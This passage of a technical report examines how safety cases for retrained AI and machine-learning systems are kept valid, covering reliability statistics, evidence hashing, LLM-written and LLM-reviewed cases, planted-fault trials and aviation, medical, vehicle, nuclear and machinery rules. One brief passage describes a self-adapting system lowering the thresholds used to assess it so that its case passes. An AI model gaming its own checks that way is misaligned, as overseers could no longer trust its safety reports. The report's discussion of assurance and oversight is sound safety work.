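| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.036% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.0037% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most just after an update. After ten demands, it reduces the expected failure probability from 8.3% to about 0.5%. After 1,000, it makes almost no difference. After 10,000, the assessor would get a lower figure by ignoring the old record, but only by relying on a prior that the conservative method was designed to avoid.

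The first of the three results never falls below 0.1%, no matter how many demands the new system completes. This is because the method assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's statements, which is that the old system's failure probability is exactly 0.1% and the new system is exactly as good. Littlewood and colleagues call this "an unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious". The floor disappears if the assessor can give the old system some chance of being perfect, as Rushby suggests for simple monitors. Assessors cannot do this for a neural network known to misread some images, but they could lower the floor by describing the old system's likely failure probability in more detail. In one example with c at 90%, the floor falls to about 0.01%.

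### Why a better system can look worse

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut sounds cautious because the new system may be better.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the old system is either perfect or fails on 10% of demands, and the assessor considers these equally likely. The new system is perfect whenever the old one is, and otherwise fails on only 1% of demands. It is never worse. Now the new system completes 100 demands without failing:

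| Prior for the new system | Chance that the imperfect version passes all 100 demands | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The old system's: 0% or 10% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| The correct one: 0% or 1% | 37% | 0.27% |

The shortcut gives a figure about 1,000 times too low. A system that fails on 10% of demands would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so passing them is strong evidence of perfection. A system that fails on 1% has a good chance of passing, so the tests leave much more doubt. An improved system can therefore pass its tests and still fail too often to be used.

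The error is usually smaller than this. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, 100,000 demands without failure reduce the worst-case expected failure probability to 0.0026%, while the shortcut would give about 0.0009%.

### How sure can an assessor be of an improvement?

The result depends heavily on c, the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. In one example with c at 90%, 100,000 successful demands are needed to support a failure probability of 0.0114%. The classical formula, at 99% confidence, requires only 40,394 for the same claim, without using the old system's record. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 demands support a claim for which the classical formula would require about 175,000.

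Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which an assessor has put a number on c, but they suggest ways to estimate it. Programmers who fix a fault are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse, so 50% would be a cautious value. Adding a safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher value. Replacing a part with a more reliable one does not guarantee a better system, because the new part may meet a specification that was wrong for the system. For instance, a robot's new edge detector might be more accurate but too slow for braking software designed around the old detector's speed.

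For a retrained network, regression tests could provide the number. In the earlier comparison, version 2 corrected 200 mistakes and introduced 100. If the versions were equally good, the 300 images that only one of them got right would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 200 to 100 would happen by chance far less than once in a million times. An assessor could therefore be almost certain that version 2 is better on average, provided the images are representative. But this works because both versions make many mistakes. If each failed on one image in 10,000, a set of 10,000 images would probably contain too few differences to show which version is better.

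Even if it is completely certain that a system is no worse, this applies only to its overall failure probability. The new version can be better overall and still misread the 100 images that the old version read correctly, which would make it worse at brick edges. A safety case that uses the old record therefore still has to report the new mistakes separately.

The requirement for the same environment excludes many of the updates that developers most want to make. If they retrain the robot for rain and then send it out in the rain, its record in fair weather doesn't meet the conditions. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics also works for an unchanged system that moves to a new environment, provided the assessor is confident that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. A quieter neighbourhood might meet that condition, but rain is unlikely to.

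Later work has extended the method. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives confidence limits from more general claims of improvement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deal with tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case chance that software will operate without failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know before sending out a robot.

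The 2020 analysis compares two systems, and its authors left longer series of versions to future work. Small doubts add up over such a series. If an assessor is 99% sure that each weekly update leaves the robot no worse, and the updates are independent, the confidence that none of a year's 52 updates made it worse is:

0.99⁵² ≈ 59%

Comparing each new version directly with one that has a long record would be better than relying on a chain of weekly comparisons. The developers would have to keep that older version, with its software and settings, in a form they can still run.

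## What evidence is needed about the process that writes the case?

Suppose version 8 of the delivery robot has passed all its tests, but the software that assembles its safety case attaches version 7's braking report because the two files have the same name. Version 8 may well be safe, and every result in the case is genuine, but the case doesn't show that version 8 can stop in time.

A renewed case can go wrong in several ways like this even if the tests were sound:

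| Error in the case | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| It cites results from another version | Version 8's case contains version 7's braking tests | Tie each result to an exact configuration |
| It keeps an assumption that has lapsed | The case assumes grey sidewalk edges after the city has painted some red | Monitor the assumption, or have someone confirm it at each renewal |
| Its template omits a new hazard | The robot now has a motorised lid, but no claim mentions trapped fingers | Review the template separately from the cases it produces |
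| Someone adjusted it until it passed | Nine drafts failed the review and the tenth passed | Keep every draft, and use an independent assessor |

An engineer who writes a case by hand can make the same mistakes, but a mistake in a template recurs in every case that software generates from it.

### Tying evidence to a configuration

File names and version numbers don't reliably identify the network a report covers, because people reuse them. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, is much more reliable because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the test software records the hash of the network it tested, the release software can compare it with the hash of the network in the robot. A mismatch would show that the braking report is out of date.

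The record must also identify the rest of the configuration, including the processor, software libraries and settings. For a robot that learns on the street, every change to the weights gives a new hash, so earlier test results almost immediately stop matching the current system. A proof that covers all permitted weights can still match the system if developers tie it to the learning algorithm and its limits instead of the current weights.

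Some owners can't calculate the hash because they don't have the model's file. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The owner of such an application could ask the model the same questions every day and compare the answers, but unchanged answers to those questions wouldn't prove that the model was unchanged.

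Even a perfect match only shows that the developers tested this configuration, not that they tested it well.

### Lapsed assumptions and incomplete templates

Tools for maintaining safety cases are better at finding outdated evidence than outdated assumptions. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and finds 26 approaches to keeping safety cases current. Two of the tools, AdvoCATE and AMASS, can identify outdated verification evidence. But the reviewers knew of no approach that handles changed assumptions about the system's surroundings, apart from some support in AMASS for updating component contracts, so an engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on such an assumption.

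The reviewers judged that 17 of the 26 approaches can also flag parts of a case that a change hasn't affected. Fifteen find only the parts a change affects directly and don't follow its effects through the rest of the argument. Seven propose verifying the system again after a change but give no guidance on what to do if the new result is bad.

Regenerating the case from a template avoids having to trace a change through an old argument, but the template then has to be correct. The approaches that update a case during operation, including ENTRUST, handle changes in configuration parameters but not new hazards or requirements. If the robot's template requires a safeguard against every hazard on a list, and nobody has added the lid to the list, the software will produce a case that looks complete but omits the lid.

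Reviewers of a template should start from the robot, its new functions and its accident reports, because the template doesn't show what it leaves out. This is especially important for AI systems whose developers discover some capabilities only after training. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such systems, and patterns for recurring problems such as model updates and risks that can only be compared with those of an existing system. They try their approach on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Authors can use a good library to find claims they might forget, but it won't cover a capability that nobody has discovered.

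### Qualifying the tools and separating the assessor

Tool qualification means showing that a program is reliable enough for its intended use. In civil aviation, DO-178C requires qualification when a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The program that fills in a safety case template could write a false claim or leave out a failed test, so it needs qualification as much as the program that runs the tests.

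Developers need less evidence about the process that writes the case if a simpler program can check the result. Tiwari's stability proof came with a function that others can verify, so they don't need to trust the search that found it. No comparable check exists for a paragraph of safety argument written by a language model, and the model may write a different paragraph the next time it runs.

The assessor also has to be separate, although Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Judges* that most reviewers know the system less well than its developers do. Reviewers who have to search hundreds of pages for the argument may check the presentation instead of the reasoning.

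When a system adapts itself, separation must also be technical, so that the managing system cannot change the tests, thresholds or templates used to assess it. If it could change them, and it kept any change that got its case accepted, it would tend to lower a threshold whenever that worked, even if nobody intended to cheat.

Even when the standard stays fixed, each new draft is another chance for a flawed one to pass review, as with the water heater's networks. An assessor who sees only the tenth draft can't tell that the first nine failed.

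Lee and colleagues propose dividing the work among three components. Developers would use a "builder" to write and update the case. A government body or accredited third party would use a "validator" to check that the evidence is authentic and the case complete. A "registry" would store the validated versions so that auditors could trace changes. The rejected versions would be worth storing as well.

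### The Composable Assurance Framework

Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, builds several of these checks into the software pipeline through which developers train and release AI systems. Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework (CAF) stores each result as a machine-readable assertion with six parts:

- the property, such as robustness to attack;
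- a description for human readers;
- the metric;
- the measured value;
- the evidence, including the hash of the tested file and a link to the test log;
- the context, such as the dataset and software version.

CAF then applies rules to these assertions, including propagation rules, which determine how an assertion changes when developers transform the thing it describes. For instance, a dataset either contains personal information or it doesn't, but a model might memorise parts of its training data. After training, CAF therefore replaces the yes-or-no assertion with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in the data.

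An aggregation rule combines assertions about several components, and a dependency rule makes one assertion valid only if certain others are. A policy then turns the result into a decision on whether to release the system.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with a score of 0.80, and CAF calculates the new score without testing the merged collection:

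(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

CAF next checks that training has stabilized for the retrieval model, which finds the documents. The model's error on separate data must stay below 0.05 for the last ten rounds, and it ends at 0.042. CAF would not accept any later result about the model's performance without this assertion.

After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of the chatbot's answers. The rate of factual errors is 2% at first, but after several weeks it rises to 5% in a sample of 1,000. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so CAF alerts the engineers. Because the rate is also above 4%, CAF automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

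Zhao presents this as a proof of concept, and it shows how the parts are meant to fit together. Zhao writes in the abstract that CAF blocks releases that break the policy, but the only intervention in the case study is the rollback after release. Zhao reports no measured running times, no comparison with human reviewers and no trial with planted faults. CAF is supposed to save time by rechecking only what depends on a change. This works only if someone has recorded every dependency.

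The combining rules need separate evidence. The score of 0.92 is an average over documents, but users ask about some documents more than others. If 60% of their questions concern the new documents, the average weighted by question is 0.86.

Another of Zhao's examples combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and gives the pair the lower score, as a "conservative" rule. Suppose each score is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right, and the pair succeeds only when both models are right. Because the models may fail on different inputs, the pair could succeed on as few as 40% of attacked inputs rather than 60%.

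The template for truthfulness also has a gap. It requires accurate documents and good retrieval, but it doesn't require the chatbot to correctly repeat what the documents say, so a chatbot that misquotes them could satisfy it.

Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had begun to ask about topics the documents covered poorly. The version CAF rolled back to may cover those topics just as badly, and its good record comes from before the questions changed. CAF responded correctly to the broken threshold, but its policy includes no check that the older version is better for the current questions.

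The monitor needs qualification too. If the automated fact-checker missed half of all errors, a true error rate of 5% would appear as 2.5%, and CAF would do nothing.

### Language models as authors

A language model could write the parts of a case that a fixed template can't. Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023). They first asked the model 19 questions about Goal Structuring Notation. Two graduate students rated its answers 1.44 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate).

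GPT-4 then wrote safety cases for an X-ray machine and for software that recognises a wet road from tyre noise. Each system already had a published case to serve as a reference. GPT-4 worked with or without information about the system, and with or without the rules of the notation. It made four attempts for each system under each of these four conditions, producing 32 cases.

| Measure | Tyre noise | X-ray machine |
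|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference, rated by people (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 3.00 | 3.38 |
| How reasonable the additions were, rated by people (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 2.69 | 2.31 |
| Similarity to the reference, calculated by software (1 is the maximum) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The calculated similarity looks much better than the human ratings. It is the cosine similarity, for which software turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and calculates:

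similarity = a · b ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The simplest version counts words. "The interlock works" and "the interlock never works" share three words, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (√3 × √4), or about 0.87, although they contradict each other. Sivakumar and colleagues produced the numbers with a language model called BERT, which captures more than word counts, but the result still measures resemblance. They note that it doesn't directly assess whether a case has the correct structure. For tyre noise, the condition with the highest similarity, 0.90, had the worst human rating for matching the reference.

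Resemblance to a reference case is an especially poor test of a renewed safety case. If software copied version 7's case and presented it as version 8's, the copy would have a similarity of 1 to the reference but be out of date. The reference may also contain mistakes, which a faithful copy would repeat.

The human rating for reasonable additions has a different weakness. In one attempt, GPT-4 added a claim that the X-ray machine complied with all relevant standards, supported by "compliance certification documents" and training records. The researchers considered these valid elements, and such documents would be relevant, but GPT-4 had no information about whether they existed.

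In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) extended the work to a third reference case, for a system that keeps a car in its lane, and estimated that GPT-4's cases are at best about 80–90% correct in structure and meaning. Neither study counted the false statements, so this isn't a measured error rate. Even 90% would be far too low, because if each element of a case had an independent 90% chance of being correct, a case with 38 elements would be free of errors less than 2% of the time.

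GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors would probably do better. They would still need access to the real test results, and someone would still have to check that each result supports the claim above it.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tried four language models as reviewers of four existing cases, from the car industry, medicine and computing. Each model judged each case by four criteria:

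- whether the evidence relates to the main claim;
- whether the structure is correct;
- whether each part is clear and complete;
- whether objections could defeat the argument.

With three ways of wording the instructions and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews.

The models rated the cases from 1, for perfect, to 5, for totally flawed. Their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4.1's ratings averaged about 2.6 and DeepSeek-R1's about 3.6. If a case needed a rating below 3 to pass, developers could often get a pass just by choosing GPT-4.1 to rate it.

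A member of the research team then rated the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall when its instructions included detailed steps and a worked example. Its reviews averaged 1.2 for how informative they were but 2.7 for usefulness, so a review can be well explained without helping the developers much. The models often called supporting documents vague when they hadn't been given those documents.

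Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate what share of flaws the models found or how many of their alarms were false. They did know that the case for a drug infusion pump used the same labels for different claims and left one claim without support. The models consistently found at least half of the five repeated labels. GPT-4.1 found all five in one review, but every model missed some in other reviews. All four models overlooked some unsupported claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also reported that a supported claim had no evidence, apparently because another claim had the same label.

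A simple program could find every repeated label, so language models are more interesting as a source of defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. In the case for a component of Baidu's self-driving software, the same test logs supported one claim about design and another about operation. DeepSeek-R1 generated a defeater from this overlap, which was that the case for deployment would fail if the logs didn't cover both claims. A human reviewer could usefully check whether they do.

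But a list of such questions is hard to grade. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes using language models to find defeaters as promising, but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts who had reviewed an earlier set agreed little about its quality. The paper proposes automating this assessment too, and tests the idea on cases for adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. If the experts disagree, though, it is unclear what the automated assessment should match.

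The four models that Yu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well miss fewer flaws. Using the same model to write and review the case would still be a bad idea, because it might miss the same flaw both times.

### Planting faults

The most direct way to test a process that writes safety cases is to give it something wrong on purpose. Trials with the robot might look like this:

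| Change made by the testers | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replace the braking results with version 7's | Reject them because the hashes don't match |
| Simulate a city that paints its sidewalk edges red | Withdraw the claims that assume grey edges |
| Add a motorised lid to the design but not to the template | Report that no claim covers the lid |
| Retrain the network on wrongly labelled pictures of brick edges | Withdraw the claim that the robot recognises such edges |
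| Change nothing | Produce a valid case without an alarm |

The last trial matters because a process that rejects every case would pass all the others. The people who choose the faults should be independent of those who built the process, because the builders would naturally think of faults they had already guarded against.

The formula for counting successful demands applies here too. If testers plant 59 faults of one kind and the process catches them all, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. Catching 59 wrong hashes is no evidence that the process would report a missing hazard, so the testers need a separate count for each kind of fault.

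Published trials of this sort seem rare. The infusion pump's repeated labels come close, but they were accidental flaws in a finished case, and nobody tested whether regenerating the case would correct them.

### Automatic approval or human review?

Automatic approval is attractive mainly because human review is slow. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. At ten minutes each, reading those documents alone would take about 67 hours. Lee and colleagues want the case to update automatically with every round of design or testing. If the robot's developers release a version each week, a single reviewer who starts again each time could not keep up.

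Reviewers could look only at what has changed, but they would then depend on software to identify the changes. If it flags 60 items a week and only five matter, reviewers may start approving items without reading them, like the train drivers who cancel a buzzer that sounds too often. They may also trust a language model's review too much, a risk that Yu and colleagues call automation bias. In either case, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that they checked the changes themselves.

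Human review is still needed where there is no good measurement. A program can confirm that an error rate is below 3%, but a person has to decide whether 3% is acceptable and whether the template includes the right hazards. Zhao accepts this and proposes signed expert reviews that the software could not replace. For example, a release might need both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an ethics reviewer's approval. Zhao proposed these reviews for later development and did not include them in the case study.

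Automatic rejection is easier to justify than automatic approval. If a hash doesn't match, the release can be stopped without expert judgement, and the usual consequence is a delay. Withdrawing a system already in use is riskier, because the older version may be worse in current conditions, and a moving vehicle can't always switch versions safely.

Automatic approval seems reasonable for small updates if people have already reviewed the template, thresholds and permitted changes, and if the process has caught planted faults of the relevant kinds. A person should review any update that introduces a new function, hazard or assumption. Developers could also plant a few faults in the cases that human reviewers receive, since there is little reason to assume that a tired reviewer catches more than the software does.

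## What changes do regulators allow, and what do they ask in return?

A company may need a regulator's permission to release an update, even after approving it internally. Regulators rarely discuss determinism and coverage together, but their rules on change affect both by setting out what must stay the same between approvals and which conditions developers need evidence for. Aviation authorities have started with models that stop learning before use. The US regulator of medical devices can approve a plan for future changes, while the US regulator of road vehicles mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong.

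### Aviation: frozen models first

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, which adapts in operation. These are usually called offline and online learning. The agency wants a separate assurance method for each.

In a presentation on the roadmap, the FAA (2024) said that learned AI creates deterministic algorithms. As a claim about repeatability, this is slightly too strong, because rounding can make a network with fixed weights give different answers for the same input. The trade publication The Air Current says more cautiously that a frozen model "may" be deterministic on suitable hardware. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a working group at the European body for aviation equipment standards, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Both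 descriptions can be true of the same network, because training often involves chance but running the trained network need not.

Developers can still retrain a learned model and release a new version. According to the roadmap, as Unmanned Airspace quotes it, data from service can show how well a version works and how urgently it needs correcting. But developers can't release updates faster than they can assure them. The FAA wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, which suggests that a small update should need less work than a new product but leaves open how to decide whether an update is small.

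For a system that keeps learning in flight, the FAA says that developers must build assurance into either the operating environment or the learning process. They could add a safety monitor to the environment, or have the system test each new configuration before using it, like the water heater with a neural network. The agency also says that the designer is responsible for how the AI performs, and that nobody can hand this responsibility to the AI. This is awkward for learning systems because the designer would have to answer for behaviour that first appears after an airline has begun operating the aircraft.

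EASA limits the use of machine learning according to how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation engineers assign each function or component a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D or below. Developers train a supervised model on examples with known answers, and an unsupervised one on examples without them. Designers can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent one backs it up, but EASA rules out such reductions inside the part of the system that contains the model. It plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

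In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asked for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". Its suggested questions for applicants include what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also expects developers to control configurations and monitor after release for worse performance and changes in the data. An applicant therefore has to address both the conditions the system is declared to cover and those the evidence covers, although EASA sets no general figure for how much evidence is enough.

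Most of these texts are not yet binding rules:

| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | A strategy, which the agency intends to update |
| EASA concept paper, issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024; following it does not guarantee approval |
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 | A proposal from November 2025 |
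| ARP6983/ED-324 | A draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

Proposed issue 03 adds systems that operate without a human present and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

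### The standard for frozen models

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, has worked on AI since 2019. Its main project, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves for machine learning. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an August FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft. The standard's first issue covers only supervised-learning models that do not adapt in use. The committee says excluding online learning limits the risk.

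The draft relies on the hazard assessment that aircraft designers already carry out. Designers can use the standard only if this assessment gives a level of C or lower. They must then meet objectives for the model's data, training and performance, which are stricter where a failure would matter more.

The draft standard and EASA's guidance both stop at level C for airborne equipment, but their limits differ for air traffic control, which has its own scales. The draft goes up to software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3 on those scales, where 1 is the strictest level. EASA's 2024 guidance excluded both levels. A developer of ground equipment could therefore meet the draft standard and still fall outside what EASA said it would initially accept.

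According to the slides, a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", although a qualified model may have recorded problems that remain open. The draft also defines safety through performance thresholds and accepted errors, so a network that will always misread some images can presumably still count as correct as a whole. Two versions could meet the same threshold with different errors, so an assessor would still have to compare them case by case.

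The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's target is now 31 December. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027. Developers will still have no agreed standard for systems that keep learning in flight.

Until the new rules arrive, the ordinary procedures for changing an aircraft apply. They distinguish minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. In Europe, a company with the right design approval can approve minor changes itself, but EASA has to approve most major ones. Retraining may leave the code and hardware untouched, so comparing software files alone could make a large change in behaviour look minor. The company would need evidence about behaviour to classify the change properly.

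### Medical devices: approval in advance

US manufacturers of medical devices generally need a new review if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

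The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also says whether updates will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same one.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the criteria each new version must meet.
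- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might affect one another and what they would do in combination.

Caption Guidance was one of the earliest devices with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law specifically provided for these plans. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of an adult's heart. In the main study (Narang and colleagues, *JAMA Cardiology*, 2021), eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. For 237 of those patients (98.8%), cardiologists judged the pictures good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

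Suppose the manufacturer of a device of this kind wants to retrain its software on more images so that it gives better directions for one view of the heart. The description in its plan names that view. The protocol requires images from hospitals that did not supply training data, and requires that nurses get usable pictures from at least 95% of patients. The impact assessment covers the risk that better directions for one view could make those for another worse. If a new version reaches 97%, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission, but the plan doesn't permit release at 94%. A version for children would need its own review because it would change who the device is for.

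However, a new version could meet the 95% criterion overall and still perform poorly for one group of patients. If one patient in ten is severely obese, and the version succeeds for 75% of them and 99.4% of other patients, its overall success rate would be 97%. The manufacturer should therefore set a separate minimum success rate for each important group, and limit how far any group's rate may fall below that of the previous version.

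These plans fix the device's intended use, the permitted kinds of change and the criteria for release, but they allow the output for a given image to change. Coverage is also fairly stable because the device must remain within its intended use, but the manufacturer has to gather evidence for each new version. This resembles Diemert and Weber's Type III, except that the regulator has already examined the procedure for accepting changes.

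The method suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee. It is less useful when an unexpected problem appears in operation, since the repair probably isn't in the plan.

### Road vehicles: permission first or recall afterwards

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and keep it valid as the product changes, partly by using safety performance indicators. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for driving, and no US federal rule makes it compulsory.

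The US federal government does not approve automated driving software before release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Some states also require permits. In California, an operator needs a permit for the roads and conditions in which it plans to drive, and must apply again before expanding them. Operators can therefore often update the driving software more freely than they can add new roads or conditions.

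Countries that use the UN's vehicle regulations, including Japan and the EU countries, approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Its original speed limit was 60 kilometres per hour, and later amendments raised it to 130. Regulation 156 covers software updates in general and requires the manufacturer to have an approved system for managing them. For each update, the manufacturer records which software is in the vehicle and checks whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval before the update is released. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update without an extension.

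UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. It would rely on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, since no list of test manoeuvres can cover city traffic.

Operators renew their safety cases under their own procedures too. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes the method used by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The method treats the safety case as something to maintain for the life of the service, and covers the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road and the running of the fleet. Before releasing new software or entering a new area, Waymo decides whether the remaining risk is reasonable. This is sensible, but the company makes the decision itself, and outsiders see only part of the evidence.

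### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo car driving around the front of such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. According to the agency, the car first stopped, then drove past while the bus's lights were still flashing.

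A test of whether the car recognises a school bus and stops might have counted this encounter as a success, because the failure came afterwards, when the car had to keep waiting. A list of conditions that includes "stopped school bus" could therefore show full coverage while omitting how long the bus stays, where the car approaches from and what other traffic does meanwhile.

In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software might let them pass a stopped school bus. Although this was legally a recall, the remedy was a software update that was supposed to make the cars stay behind stopped buses. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval before installing the update, which it said was on the affected fleet by 17 November.

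Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count 19 violations since the start of the school year. It told NHTSA that at least five came after Waymo said it had changed the software. Reports of violations continued after 17 November, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

The reports show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. Measuring that would require the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after the change. Even a month without violations would prove little, because supporting a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without one. The evidence available on the day of the update would not have justified changing "fails at school buses" to "fixed at school buses" in a renewed safety case.

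### Nuclear plants: assume that learning has stopped

British nuclear operators need a safety case and have to control every modification that could affect safety. They sort modifications by how much harm a mistake could do, using a procedure that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees. An operator can usually approve minor modifications under its own arrangements, but ONR can require the operator to get its agreement for more serious ones.

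Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the ONR, covers how AI could fit into this system. Adelard accepts that continuous learning would help where conditions change slowly. However, an operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Adelard therefore assumes, with stated exceptions, that training ends before deployment.

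Engineers could prove this condition, invariance, for the oven but probably not for most large networks. There may still be exceptions where something other than the network ensures safety, as in Winther and Fredriksen's arrangement for plants with an independent safety function. Adelard similarly recommends analysing the whole system, including its human operators, before the AI component.

The plant can change even when the model is frozen. If the model predicts when pumps need maintenance and engineers replace the pumps with another make, its training data may no longer represent them. The operator would have changed only the pumps, so the modification procedure has to link that change to the AI. Adelard also expects bought-in software to contain more and more code written by language models. An operator could receive such code in a routine update, with no sign that the supplier had changed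 how it writes software.

The report is advice to the ONR and does not bind operators, but it suggests that operators who propose a continuously learning system would have to prove a great deal.

### Machinery: is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. An example might be a camera system that stops a press when someone comes too close. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised to do this work.

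*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither this regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a network that learned during development but is now frozen needs the outside assessment. A broad reading would require it because the network acquired its behaviour by learning, while a narrow reading would require it only for components that change in use.

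A manufacturer can choose among three routes. The last column of this table is an interpretation of what each would mean for updates.

| Route | What the notified body examines | Consequence for a retrained component |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, followed by the manufacturer's own production control | A sample product and its documentation | The new network differs from the sample, so the body may have to look again |
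| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality management system | Frequent updates are easier, but much depends on the quality of the process |
| Unit verification | One individual product | Suits a single special machine better than a fleet with regular updates |

The AI Act adds requirements for data, documentation and risk management, and lets the notified body ask for access to the model and its training data. It also has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

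Locherer and colleagues note that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing this kind of AI, and that there may be too few of these bodies. They propose that manufacturers submit a safety case with precise claims that an assessor can check one at a time, without retesting the complete system. Safety performance indicators would show whether the claims still hold in operation. For example, an indicator for a system that detects people might count failures in successive camera frames, with five in a row casting doubt on the safety case.

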